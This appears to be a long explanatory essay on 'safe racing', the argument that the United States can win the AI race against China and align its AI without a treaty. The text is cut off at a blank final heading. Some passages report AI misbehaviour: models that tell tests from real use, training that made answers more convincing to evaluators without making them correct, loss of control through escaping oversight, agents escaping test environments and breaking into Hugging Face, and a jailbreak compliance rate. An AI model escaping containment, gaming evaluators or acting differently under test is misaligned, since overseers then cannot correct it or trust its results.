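# Safe racing: can a state that aligns its own AI do without international cooperation?

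## What does the safe-racing view claim?

Safe racing is the view that a leading state can win the race to advanced artificial intelligence and make its own AI safe, and therefore needs no safety agreement with rivals, at least until it has won. In current debates the leading state is the United States and the rival is China. The view is common in American strategy writing from 2024 and 2025. It appeals because the United States can fund its own research and guard its own secrets, whereas a treaty depends on China. Critics think the plan is self-defeating.

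### Aligned AI, loss of control and superintelligence

An aligned AI reliably does what its developers intend, even when it could do otherwise unnoticed. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behavior line by line, and a system can learn something other than what they meant to teach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research published that February, describes an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. In another experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators, but their answers were no more often correct. Leading models can also sometimes tell a test from real use, which makes a clean test result weaker evidence that they are aligned. The report describes alignment in general as an open scientific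 problem.

An AI system that perfectly carries out one government's intentions is aligned in this sense, but that government's rivals may fear it more than a faulty system.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this would require three conditions: the system is able to escape oversight, it tends to use that ability, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

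Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that roughly matches people across most tasks. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to refer to AI in general as "super intelligence," President Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The strategy literature still uses the word in its narrower sense.

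### Leads and decisive advantages

A lead is the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do today. Months are a more useful measure of it than chips or test scores because safety depends on how long the leader can pause before someone passes it. Spending the lead means using some of that time for safety work instead of further capability, and letting the follower come closer. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, gives two examples: a six-month delay at a critical moment, and shifting a large share of computing power to alignment research. The safety margin is the time and effort a developer can give to safety before a rival overtakes it.

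A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder override any rival's military power, including its nuclear deterrent. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out what gaining one would require. Military capability would have to jump very fast, because if it rose gradually, other states could keep pace or interfere with the project before it succeeded. The new AI would also have to defeat nuclear retaliation, because a state that can still destroy its enemy's cities can still deter an attack. Katzke and Futerman grant that AI could meet these conditions, but only for the sake of argument. The political scientist James Fearon rejects this. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that AGI will give no state a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear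 power, or a perfect defense.

The safe-racing view requires the leader to spend part of its lead on safety and still keep enough of it for a decisive advantage. If the leader is *L* months ahead, needs *a* months of extra safety work, and must finish at least *d* months ahead for its advantage to be decisive, the plan works only if *L* ≥ *a* + *d*. If the safety work takes six months, a leader that starts 24 months ahead will still be 18 months ahead afterwards, but one that starts two months ahead will be four months behind. This is a simplification, because safety work can run alongside capability work and the follower's speed can change. But it shows why advocates of racing care so much about whether the lead is two years or two months.

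### Relative gains and the security dilemma

States sometimes refuse bargains that would leave both sides better off. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that a state with no higher authority to protect it asks who will gain more from a bargain, not only whether both will gain. Joseph Grieco added in 1988 that such a state may turn down cooperation even when it trusts its partner not to cheat, because the partner might come out stronger. Relative gains are what a state gains compared with its rival. A joint slowdown in AI could spare the United States and China a disaster and still look like a bad deal in Washington if it gave China time to catch up.

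A security dilemma is a situation in which one state's defensive measures make another less secure and provoke it to respond. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that its severity depends on whether attack is easier than defense and whether observers can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. When attack is easier and the preparations look alike, even states that want only to be left alone end up arming against each other.

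If superintelligence did confer a decisive advantage, it would favor the attacker about as heavily as anything could. It is less clear whether outsiders could recognize a threatening project. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, hold that the civilian and military uses of AI are deeply intertwined and often functionally identical. Katzke and Futerman think that a project to build superintelligence would stand out from ordinary commercial AI. The disagreement matters a good deal because verification, the means by which each party to an agreement checks that the others comply, requires activity that outsiders can identify.

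### Never, later or now: three positions on agreements

The strongest claim is that a leading state that aligns its own AI never needs an international agreement, because that AI will protect it from whatever others build. Few authors defend this outright, but politicians sometimes say something close to it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes a post by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any nation but the United States set the global standard. Bessent himself later negotiated with China about AI, so the post is weak evidence of a settled doctrine.

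Many authors whom critics call racers take the more moderate position that their side should gain the lead first and negotiate afterwards. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who wrote *Situational Awareness*, would offer China a deal once an American victory is clear. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has sketched a coalition of democracies that gains the advantage and then offers others a share of the benefits. These authors don't oppose agreements as such, but they object to making one while the race is still close because they fear breakout, in which a party to the agreement suddenly rushes to develop the forbidden capability.

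Others want states to cooperate before anyone has won the race. Katzke and Futerman are among them, and they describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Proposals for early cooperation range from shared safety standards and controls on computing power to a single international project or a worldwide moratorium. Waiting is also risky because of the commitment problem, which is that a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later.

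Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, advise the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, because nobody knows which course is best, according to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473*.

### Six conditions

Whether its holders reject agreements for good or only for now, safe racing depends on the following:

1. The lead is real and lasts. If the follower is only weeks behind, or closes the gap as fast as the leader opens it, there is nothing to spend.
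2. The leader spends its lead on safety. Months in hand do no good if a government or a company uses all of them to pull further ahead.
3. Developers can finish alignment in that time. This is a bet on the schedule of a scientific problem that nobody has yet solved.
4. The state's own companies act as one. In the United States the most capable AI comes from frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models of their time, and they compete with one another. A lab that pauses alone may simply hand its place to a domestic competitor.
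5. Rivals neither steal the technology nor attack. Theft can wipe out a lead overnight, and a state that expects permanent defeat has a reason to strike before it comes.
6. The leader's AI can contain other states' unsafe AI, or the leader can impose rules on them. Otherwise the leader has made only its own systems safe.

The last condition has two parts because the view has two forms. The first holds that a safe leader never needs an agreement, and it relies on containment. In the second, the state leads first and negotiates afterwards, relying on a decisive advantage for the power to impose terms.

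The view needs all six conditions at once. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all six holding would be about 26 percent (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). They are surely not independent. A state that guards its secrets well keeps its lead for longer, and a longer lead makes it easier to give up some of that lead for alignment work. But some of the conditions conflict, because the more decisive the leader's advantage looks, the more reason a rival has to attack while it still can. Advocates can fairly answer that an international agreement also depends on several conditions, and that racing only has to be less dangerous than the alternative.

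Critics make two main replies. The first is that racing uses up the time needed for safety work, because fierce rivalry rewards companies and countries for cutting corners, as Miles Brundage argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. The second is that a rival's unsafe system endangers everyone, however careful the leader is.

### How the race idea reached Washington

According to a speaker in a Carnegie Endowment discussion, American officials began to treat China as their main strategic rival in Trump's first term, and the Biden administration largely kept that outlook. Transformer dates the fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not prepared and recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon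 spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

ChatGPT came out a month later, and the argument in Washington changed. Transformer reports that three ideas spread among officials and their advisers: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage." A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, traces that last phrase to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and considers it key to understanding how Silicon Valley thinks about AI. Together, these ideas made it urgent to stop China from building AGI first, and chips were the obvious place to apply pressure. Transformer's history is critical, and its writer has co-authored a paper against the race narrative, so its suggestions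 about motive deserve more caution than its chronology.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A month later, Katzke and Futerman judged that this thinking had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy. Most policymakers in Washington still wanted a general technological edge over China, which does not require racing to build superintelligence.

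Trump kept the idea of an AI race but changed what counts as winning. On returning to office in January 2025, he rescinded Biden's order on AI, which had imposed basic safety reporting requirements on AI companies, as Lawfare recounts. In July the White House published an AI Action Plan whose opening sentence describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance." In Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, Colin Kahl objected that the plan treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. Yet several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. For David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, winning meant that the world runs on American technology. A country can win that contest for market share without gaining the sudden military advantage that lead-first authors have in mind.

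By autumn 2026 the Trump administration was both racing China on AI and talking to it. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Trump telling reporters that September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Later that month he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to have a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would count. Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

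The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump spoke there against global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A day later, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

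## What is the case for winning first and aligning at home?

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the most complete argument for winning first in June 2024, in "The Free World Must Prevail." He begins with military power, then turns to safety, and ends with why he distrusts treaties. Company heads and American officials have since made parts of the same case, usually the parts about power.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

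In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a one-year lead would equal at least ten years of ordinary progress. A lead of two or three years would then match the gap in the Gulf War, when he estimates that the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but lost the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

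Aschenbrenner thinks such an advantage would extend to nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He adds that even a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI begins to improve itself very quickly.

He writes that he does not know what the right values are. He trusts free societies because they can correct their mistakes, not because he thinks American leaders are wiser than Chinese ones. Past dictators had to worry about coups and revolts, but one whose soldiers and police were obedient machines might rule forever. On this view, losing the race would be a catastrophe even if the winner's AI were perfectly aligned.

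Aschenbrenner also takes the danger of misaligned AI seriously. He argues that in a neck-and-neck race, each side would rush through the most dangerous stretch of development for fear that the other would get there first. A two-month lead would leave no safety margin, while a two-year lead would leave room for his six-month delay. His critics agree that a close race is dangerous, but they want to call off the race, whereas he wants to make it less close.

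He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful." He reasons that a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. Each party would be tempted to break the treaty and race ahead, and would fear that the other was about to do so.

In a footnote, Aschenbrenner explains why he does not expect AI agreements to work as well as nuclear ones. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated deep cuts but kept thousands of warheads each. Cheating would have gained neither side much, because a state that secretly built more bombs would still have faced destruction. But if no state had nuclear weapons, one that secretly built a few could threaten all the others. Aschenbrenner thinks that fast technological change makes disarmament unstable in the same way, and he cites the naval limits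 that the great powers agreed on after the First World War. A ban on superintelligence would resemble complete nuclear disarmament, since the first party to break it might gain everything.

The distinction is sound, but it doesn't settle the matter. Breakout is worthwhile only if the cheater can gain a decisive advantage before the others notice and catch up. Let *d* again be the decisive lead in months, and let *w* be the number of months the other parties need to discover a secret project and match it. Cheating fails as long as *w* is smaller than *d*. Aschenbrenner argues that *d* may be very small, but he says almost nothing about *w*, which depends on verification.

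Aschenbrenner's two main claims fit together because both are stronger if a short lead is decisive. If three months is enough, a country with a two-year lead could spend 21 months on safety and still win, while a treaty would have to expose cheating within three months. If a decisive lead takes two years, inspectors have far more time, but the leading country has none to spare for safety. He expects fast progress, which would make a large lead most useful and a treaty most fragile. Someone who expects slower progress should find both claims weaker.

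He concludes that the main hope, perhaps the only one, is for an alliance of democracies to get well ahead, then enforce safety rules on everyone else and offer China a deal once victory is clear. His precedent is nuclear nonproliferation, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and backed the rules with its military power. But when the Nonproliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, the Soviet Union had a large nuclear arsenal and helped sponsor the treaty. That looks more like two rivals agreeing to restrain third parties than a victor setting terms.

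### A coalition of democracies

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei bases his case on politics rather than on the danger of a hurried race. He sees no reason to expect AI to favor democracy by itself, and thinks it will probably make propaganda and surveillance more effective. He concludes that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives.

Amodei's "current guess" at how to get it is an entente strategy, a name he takes from a then-forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and would offer a share of the benefits to any country that supported it. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology. As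 more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off joining than competing with a stronger opponent. At best, he writes, the result could be an "eternal 1991," in which democracies keep the dominant position they had when the Soviet Union fell.

Aschenbrenner would save his offer to China for the end, while Amodei would make offers to a growing group of countries throughout. Under either plan, China would negotiate only after losing most of its bargaining power.

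In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled American ones on some tasks at a lower cost, and many people concluded that export controls on chips had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the company had come close to American models seven to ten months older, at about the price to be expected from the usual fall in costs. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

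Amodei wrote that if China obtained the chips, both it and the United States would have powerful AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If China could not obtain them, the United States and its allies would have powerful AI to themselves, at least for a while. That temporary lead might become lasting, since AI can help build better AI. Amodei thought smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide a hundred billion.

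This essay gives reasons for having a lead and none for spending it. Alignment plays no part in the argument.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had made a simpler appeal in The Washington Post in July 2024. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’* (Ma, 2024) quotes him as writing that the world must choose between AI led by democracies and AI led by authoritarian states, and that there is "no third option." According to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he wanted better protection against theft, many more data centers and power plants, and clear rules on exports and foreign investment. He also wanted an American-led coalition to set up new international institutions, perhaps modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A safety agreement between the two camps would have been a third option, and he did not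 discuss why it was impossible.

Altman and Amodei both run companies that would profit from public help with data centers and from weaker Chinese competitors. That is a reason to check their arguments, but it does not refute them. Anthropic has also given up business for its position. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operate, according to *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, the Senate testimony of its head of national security (Chhabra, 2025).

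### The race in official documents

Official statements contain much less about safety. The Manhattan-style project comes first among the 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. They proposed two specific measures, neither of which concerns alignment. Congress would let the executive branch sign large multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating to ensure the project received national priority.

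A few months later Axios (2025) asked two of the commissioners whether they had considered that humans could lose control of AGI. Michael Kuiken answered that he would rather the United States had the technology than China, and that people would have to confront risks along the way. His first point, about who should own AGI, has no bearing on whether the owner could control it.

Kuiken also said that Washington should assume that China might at any time turn out to be more advanced than expected. That is a reasonable precaution for a defense planner, but it conflicts with safe racing, because a government that never trusts its lead will never feel free to give up some of it to align its AI.

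The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan promoted exports of American AI technology. Such exports can win customers and allies, but they do not by themselves give a developer more time for safety work.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) returns to the safety argument and describes two possible futures. In one, Washington stops chip smuggling, cuts off Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in foreign data centers, and curbs distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a competitor's model. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China doesn't match the best 2028 systems until 2029 or 2030. In the other future, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China also puts its models to use faster than the United States does, and authoritarian governments shape the rules for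 AI. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the American lead was at least several months.

Like Aschenbrenner, the company warns that close competition would push labs to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It adds that Chinese labs are less careful. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. American government testers found that, when they used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models they tested alongside it.

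These numbers come from a competitor's paper, but the gap is large. They mostly concern misuse, and a model that refuses to help any criminal can still escape its developers' control. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a lab could align a superintelligence.

In Anthropic's good scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028. A country that used its lead to slow down and work on alignment would see that lead shrink. Democracies use the extra time to set international norms and secure their computer systems, but the paper does not describe a pause or a large shift of computing power to alignment. Anthropic does say it supports safety talks with Chinese experts, which it expects to go best when the United States is far ahead.

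Amodei proposed more domestic regulation that same year in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He still wants a democratic coalition that denies chips to its adversaries, and he compares an army three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. But he also wants the United States to regulate its most powerful models roughly as it regulates aircraft. Outside experts would test them for dangers including loss of control, and the government could block a release. By September he was calling for a slowdown.

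### What would safety at home cost?

If rules like these made the United States lose the race to China, the plan to win first and align at home would be self-defeating. The best-known estimate of their cost is in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He considers the bills under debate in 2025, chiefly in California and New York. They would require the largest AI companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

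Alexander starts with two nonprofits that already do such testing, METR and Apollo Research, whose yearly budgets he puts at $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work. That is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that he expected OpenAI to spend on training GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 percent of training costs. He adds another 1 percent for the next round of rules, such as outside audits. The United States had about ten times China's computing power when he wrote, so after giving up that 2 percent it could train a model 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of ten times as large.

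Alexander equates the tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of that advantage, a 2 percent rise in costs would shorten it by three to six days, and even a 10 percent rise by only two weeks to a month. Selling advanced chips to China could shorten it far more, since by the estimates he cites it might cut the American advantage to about twofold. He thinks some safety rules could even lengthen the lead, because a data center that an AI cannot hack its way out of is also harder for a Chinese spy to hack into.

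This convincingly answers the claim that light regulation will lose the race. But Alexander estimated the cost of complying with certain bills, and safe racing may require much more expensive measures. The table applies his conversion between computing power and time to several measures, on the assumption that computing power moved to alignment adds nothing to capability.

| Measure | Time lost from a lead of one to two years | Tenfold advantage falls to |
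|---|---|---|
| Light rules (2 percent of training costs) | 3 to 6 days | 9.8 times |
| Much heavier rules (10 percent) | 2 weeks to a month | 9.1 times |
| Moving 30 percent of computing power to alignment | 2 to 4 months | 7 times |
| A six-month pause | 6 months | 3 to 6 times |

Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would thus use up between a quarter and a half of the lead that Alexander describes. Alexander accepts that stronger rules could one day slow American AI substantially, and he worries about the 2030s, when he expects China to have solved its chip shortage. He also points out that most supporters of a complete pause want a treaty that binds China too. They are therefore not trying to let China win the race, but their version of a pause, the safety measure that would slow American AI the most, requires an international agreement, which safe racing was supposed to make unnecessary.

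### Which conditions do they argue for?

Safe racing depends on six conditions, and these authors focus mostly on the lead. They argue that chip controls and better security can preserve it, and Anthropic thinks good policy could stretch it from several months to as much as two years. None of them claims it will last by itself. Aschenbrenner says American labs' poor security makes it easy for China to steal their secrets, so he sees protection against theft as a task still to be done.

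They also argue that a large lead would let the United States impose rules on others. Aschenbrenner argues this in detail and even discusses submarines, while Amodei mostly assumes that superior AI will bring superior force.

They mostly assume that the leader would spend its lead on safety. Aschenbrenner explains why a government would be able to slow down, but not why one that had just raced for its survival would choose to. Amodei's binding tests come closest to a mechanism, because they could stop a release even if the company didn't want to wait. They also don't show that the lead would be long enough to finish alignment. Aschenbrenner gives six months as an example and doesn't derive the figure from the state of the research.

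The rivalry among American companies also gets little attention. Kuiken said the government would have to run its AGI project through contracts with AI companies, and a contract does not stop a company from racing the others. In Anthropic's good scenario, several American labs are still at the frontier in 2028. Aschenbrenner leaves the organization of the American effort to his next chapter, "The Project." Later, in July 2026, Altman proposed an American-led international forum that could restrain the labs and guard against commercial pressure toward "unsafe racing," as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

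Aschenbrenner concedes that rivals may attack. He expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes in the early period, including strikes on the data centers that run an enemy's superintelligence, and he hopes that offering the losing side terms will persuade it not to attack. These writers say least about containment. Amodei wants the coalition's members to defend one another against their adversaries' AI, but neither he nor the others explain how a safe American system would stop an unsafe one that had already escaped its makers in another country.

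## How large is the American lead, and would it be decisive?

The best American AI models are probably six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones, well short of the two-year lead Aschenbrenner had in mind. The American lead in computing power is larger and harder to steal. Whether either lead would let the United States prevail over a nuclear-armed rival depends mostly on how fast AI progress becomes and how quickly a military can turn it into weapons.

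### The gap in months

Analysts measure the gap in months by finding how long ago an American model first matched a Chinese model's test results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind, because it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5. But in mathematics it nearly matched the top American models, according to The Decoder.

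The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The gap may have narrowed recently. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable of them when it came out, though still behind the leading American models.

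CAISI's results also suggest that the gap is widening, while an independent index consulted by The Decoder shows it staying roughly constant. The Decoder suspects that CAISI, as a government body, has a political agenda. But the choice of tests could explain the difference without any bias, as results for the Chinese model Kimi K3 show. Its maker, Moonshot AI, published results on 35 benchmarks in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. It also came third on an independent index. Yet British and American government testers found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks such as developing exploits, a result that would matter more to a military planner (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*,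 2026).

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index went further and declared the gap "effectively closed." Business Today (2026) reports that in March the top American model led by 2.7 percent on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap* gives the ratings as 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for China's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. The percentage means very little, because Arena ratings work like chess ratings and have no natural zero. A difference of 39 points means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. Such a small difference in ordinary users' preferences is compatible with a gap of eight months on harder work.

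All these comparisons cover only publicly available models. Labs also have models they have not released, and OpenAI cancelled one release in September 2026 over safety concerns. Outsiders don't know how long labs in either country hold back their best models, but if American labs did so for three months and Chinese labs for one, the real lead would be two months longer than the public one.

The most recent estimate of the American lead is six to nine months, from Dan Wang, a writer on China, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (Hoover Institution, November 2026). CAISI's estimate and Epoch AI's long-run average both fall within that range.

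### The gap in computing power

Wang also estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. Parrack (2026) puts the ratio at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organization Forethought.

One site illustrates how researchers arrive at such numbers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, for Epoch AI. They bought satellite images and examined the cooling equipment on and around the buildings, since almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated that four buildings could supply chips with 286 megawatts. Three of the buildings appeared to be running. They then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips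 were probably inside, and arrived at about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B.

A 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick for AI chips. The whole site therefore has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

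China has plenty of electricity but too few good chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) calculates that Huawei will produce roughly 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

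Several American companies share the country's chips, so no single lab has nine times the computing power of its Chinese rival. Parrack puts the advantage of a leading American lab at about 3.5 times. Adding chips also speeds up research less than proportionally, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research perhaps 1.9 times as fast.

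### How a lead shrinks

By most measures the American lead has not been growing quickly, although it should be if American labs do research almost twice as fast. One likely reason is that a follower can copy much of what the leader has to discover.

Stealing a model's weights would be the quickest way to catch up. The weights are files, and anyone who copies them has the finished model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, describes 38 distinct ways to attack a lab and steal them, from bribing employees to exploiting software flaws. Parrack, who cites that report, wrote in October 2026 that frontier labs were still not on track to withstand a state's spies and would probably need help to do so. He calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight. That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped their test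 environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Containing agents is a different problem from stopping spies, but the episode gives reason to doubt the labs' defenses.

A secret theft would be especially bad for safe racing, because a government that believed it was eight months ahead might pause for six months and then discover that its rival had been level from the start.

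Theft would not close the gap in computing power, however. China could run a stolen model on its own chips, but it could run far fewer copies than the United States could, and it would have less computing power to build the next model.

Distillation, or training a model on a rival's answers, transfers skills that the rival spent a great deal of money developing, and it doesn't require a break-in. It works only on models the company doing it can query, so a lab can protect its newest model by not releasing it, though it then loses sales. The commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, lists distillation, smuggled chips and rented chips as the three American resources that kept Chinese labs close. He reports that Washington and the American labs moved against all three in November 2026, and he expects the lead to grow to nine months, from between three and six.

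Until then, Chinese companies that could not import the best Nvidia chips legally rented remote access to them in other countries' data centers. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such access could make up a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. If the new rules removed that third, a ratio of nine to one would become about thirteen to one. Tencent's president said the rules would probably delay the training of its next models. This is good evidence that export controls hurt Chinese companies, but it also means part of the lead depends on rules that a later administration could relax.

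Published research spreads ideas to everyone, and the labs have become more careful about publishing. When the evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Such secrecy protects a lead but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the leader is being careful.

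Researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs, which at present probably helps the United States more than China. Wang writes that American labs attract many Chinese researchers with higher pay and better access to computing power. The advantage could reverse if those researchers felt unwelcome and went home.

### What a lead of eight months is worth

The length of the tasks that AI can complete makes the meaning of these months more concrete. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how many hours a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

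Suppose that time horizons double every 3.6 months on both sides, that the leader's best model has reached 27 hours, and that the follower is *L* months behind. The leader's horizon is then 2^(*L*/3.6) times the follower's. With an eight-month lead, the ratio is about 4.7, so the leader's model can do 27 hours of work, more than three working days, when the follower's can do just under six hours.

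If the leader stops improving its models for three months while the follower continues, the follower's horizon grows by a factor of about 1.8. The table shows the result of this pause for several estimates of the lead.

| Lead before the pause | Follower's time horizon before the pause | Follower's time horizon after three months | Lead left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch AI, open-weight models) | 12.5 hours | 22 hours | 1 month |
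| 6 months (Wang, low estimate) | 8.5 hours | 15 hours | 3 months |
| 8 months (CAISI) | 6 hours | 10 hours | 5 months |
| 9 months (Wang, high estimate) | 5 hours | 8.5 hours | 6 months |

On most estimates, the United States thus seems able to pause for three months without losing its lead. The six-month delay that Aschenbrenner gave as an example would use up a six-month lead and cut an eight-month lead to two months. It is also unclear whether even six months would be enough to solve alignment.

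The calculation could be too pessimistic about pausing. A follower that depends on distillation has less to learn from once the leader stops releasing better models, so it might slow down too. Parrack adds that the leader could pause research and still use the AI it already has.

The measure has weaknesses, though most affect the hours more than the ratios. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would shift the leader and the follower together. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes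 to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This irregularity lies between two and 30 minutes, far below the horizons in the table.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a more serious objection. Naam compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and a battlefield is messier still, so a fivefold advantage on METR's tasks may be worth much less in war.

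### From the Gulf War to superintelligence

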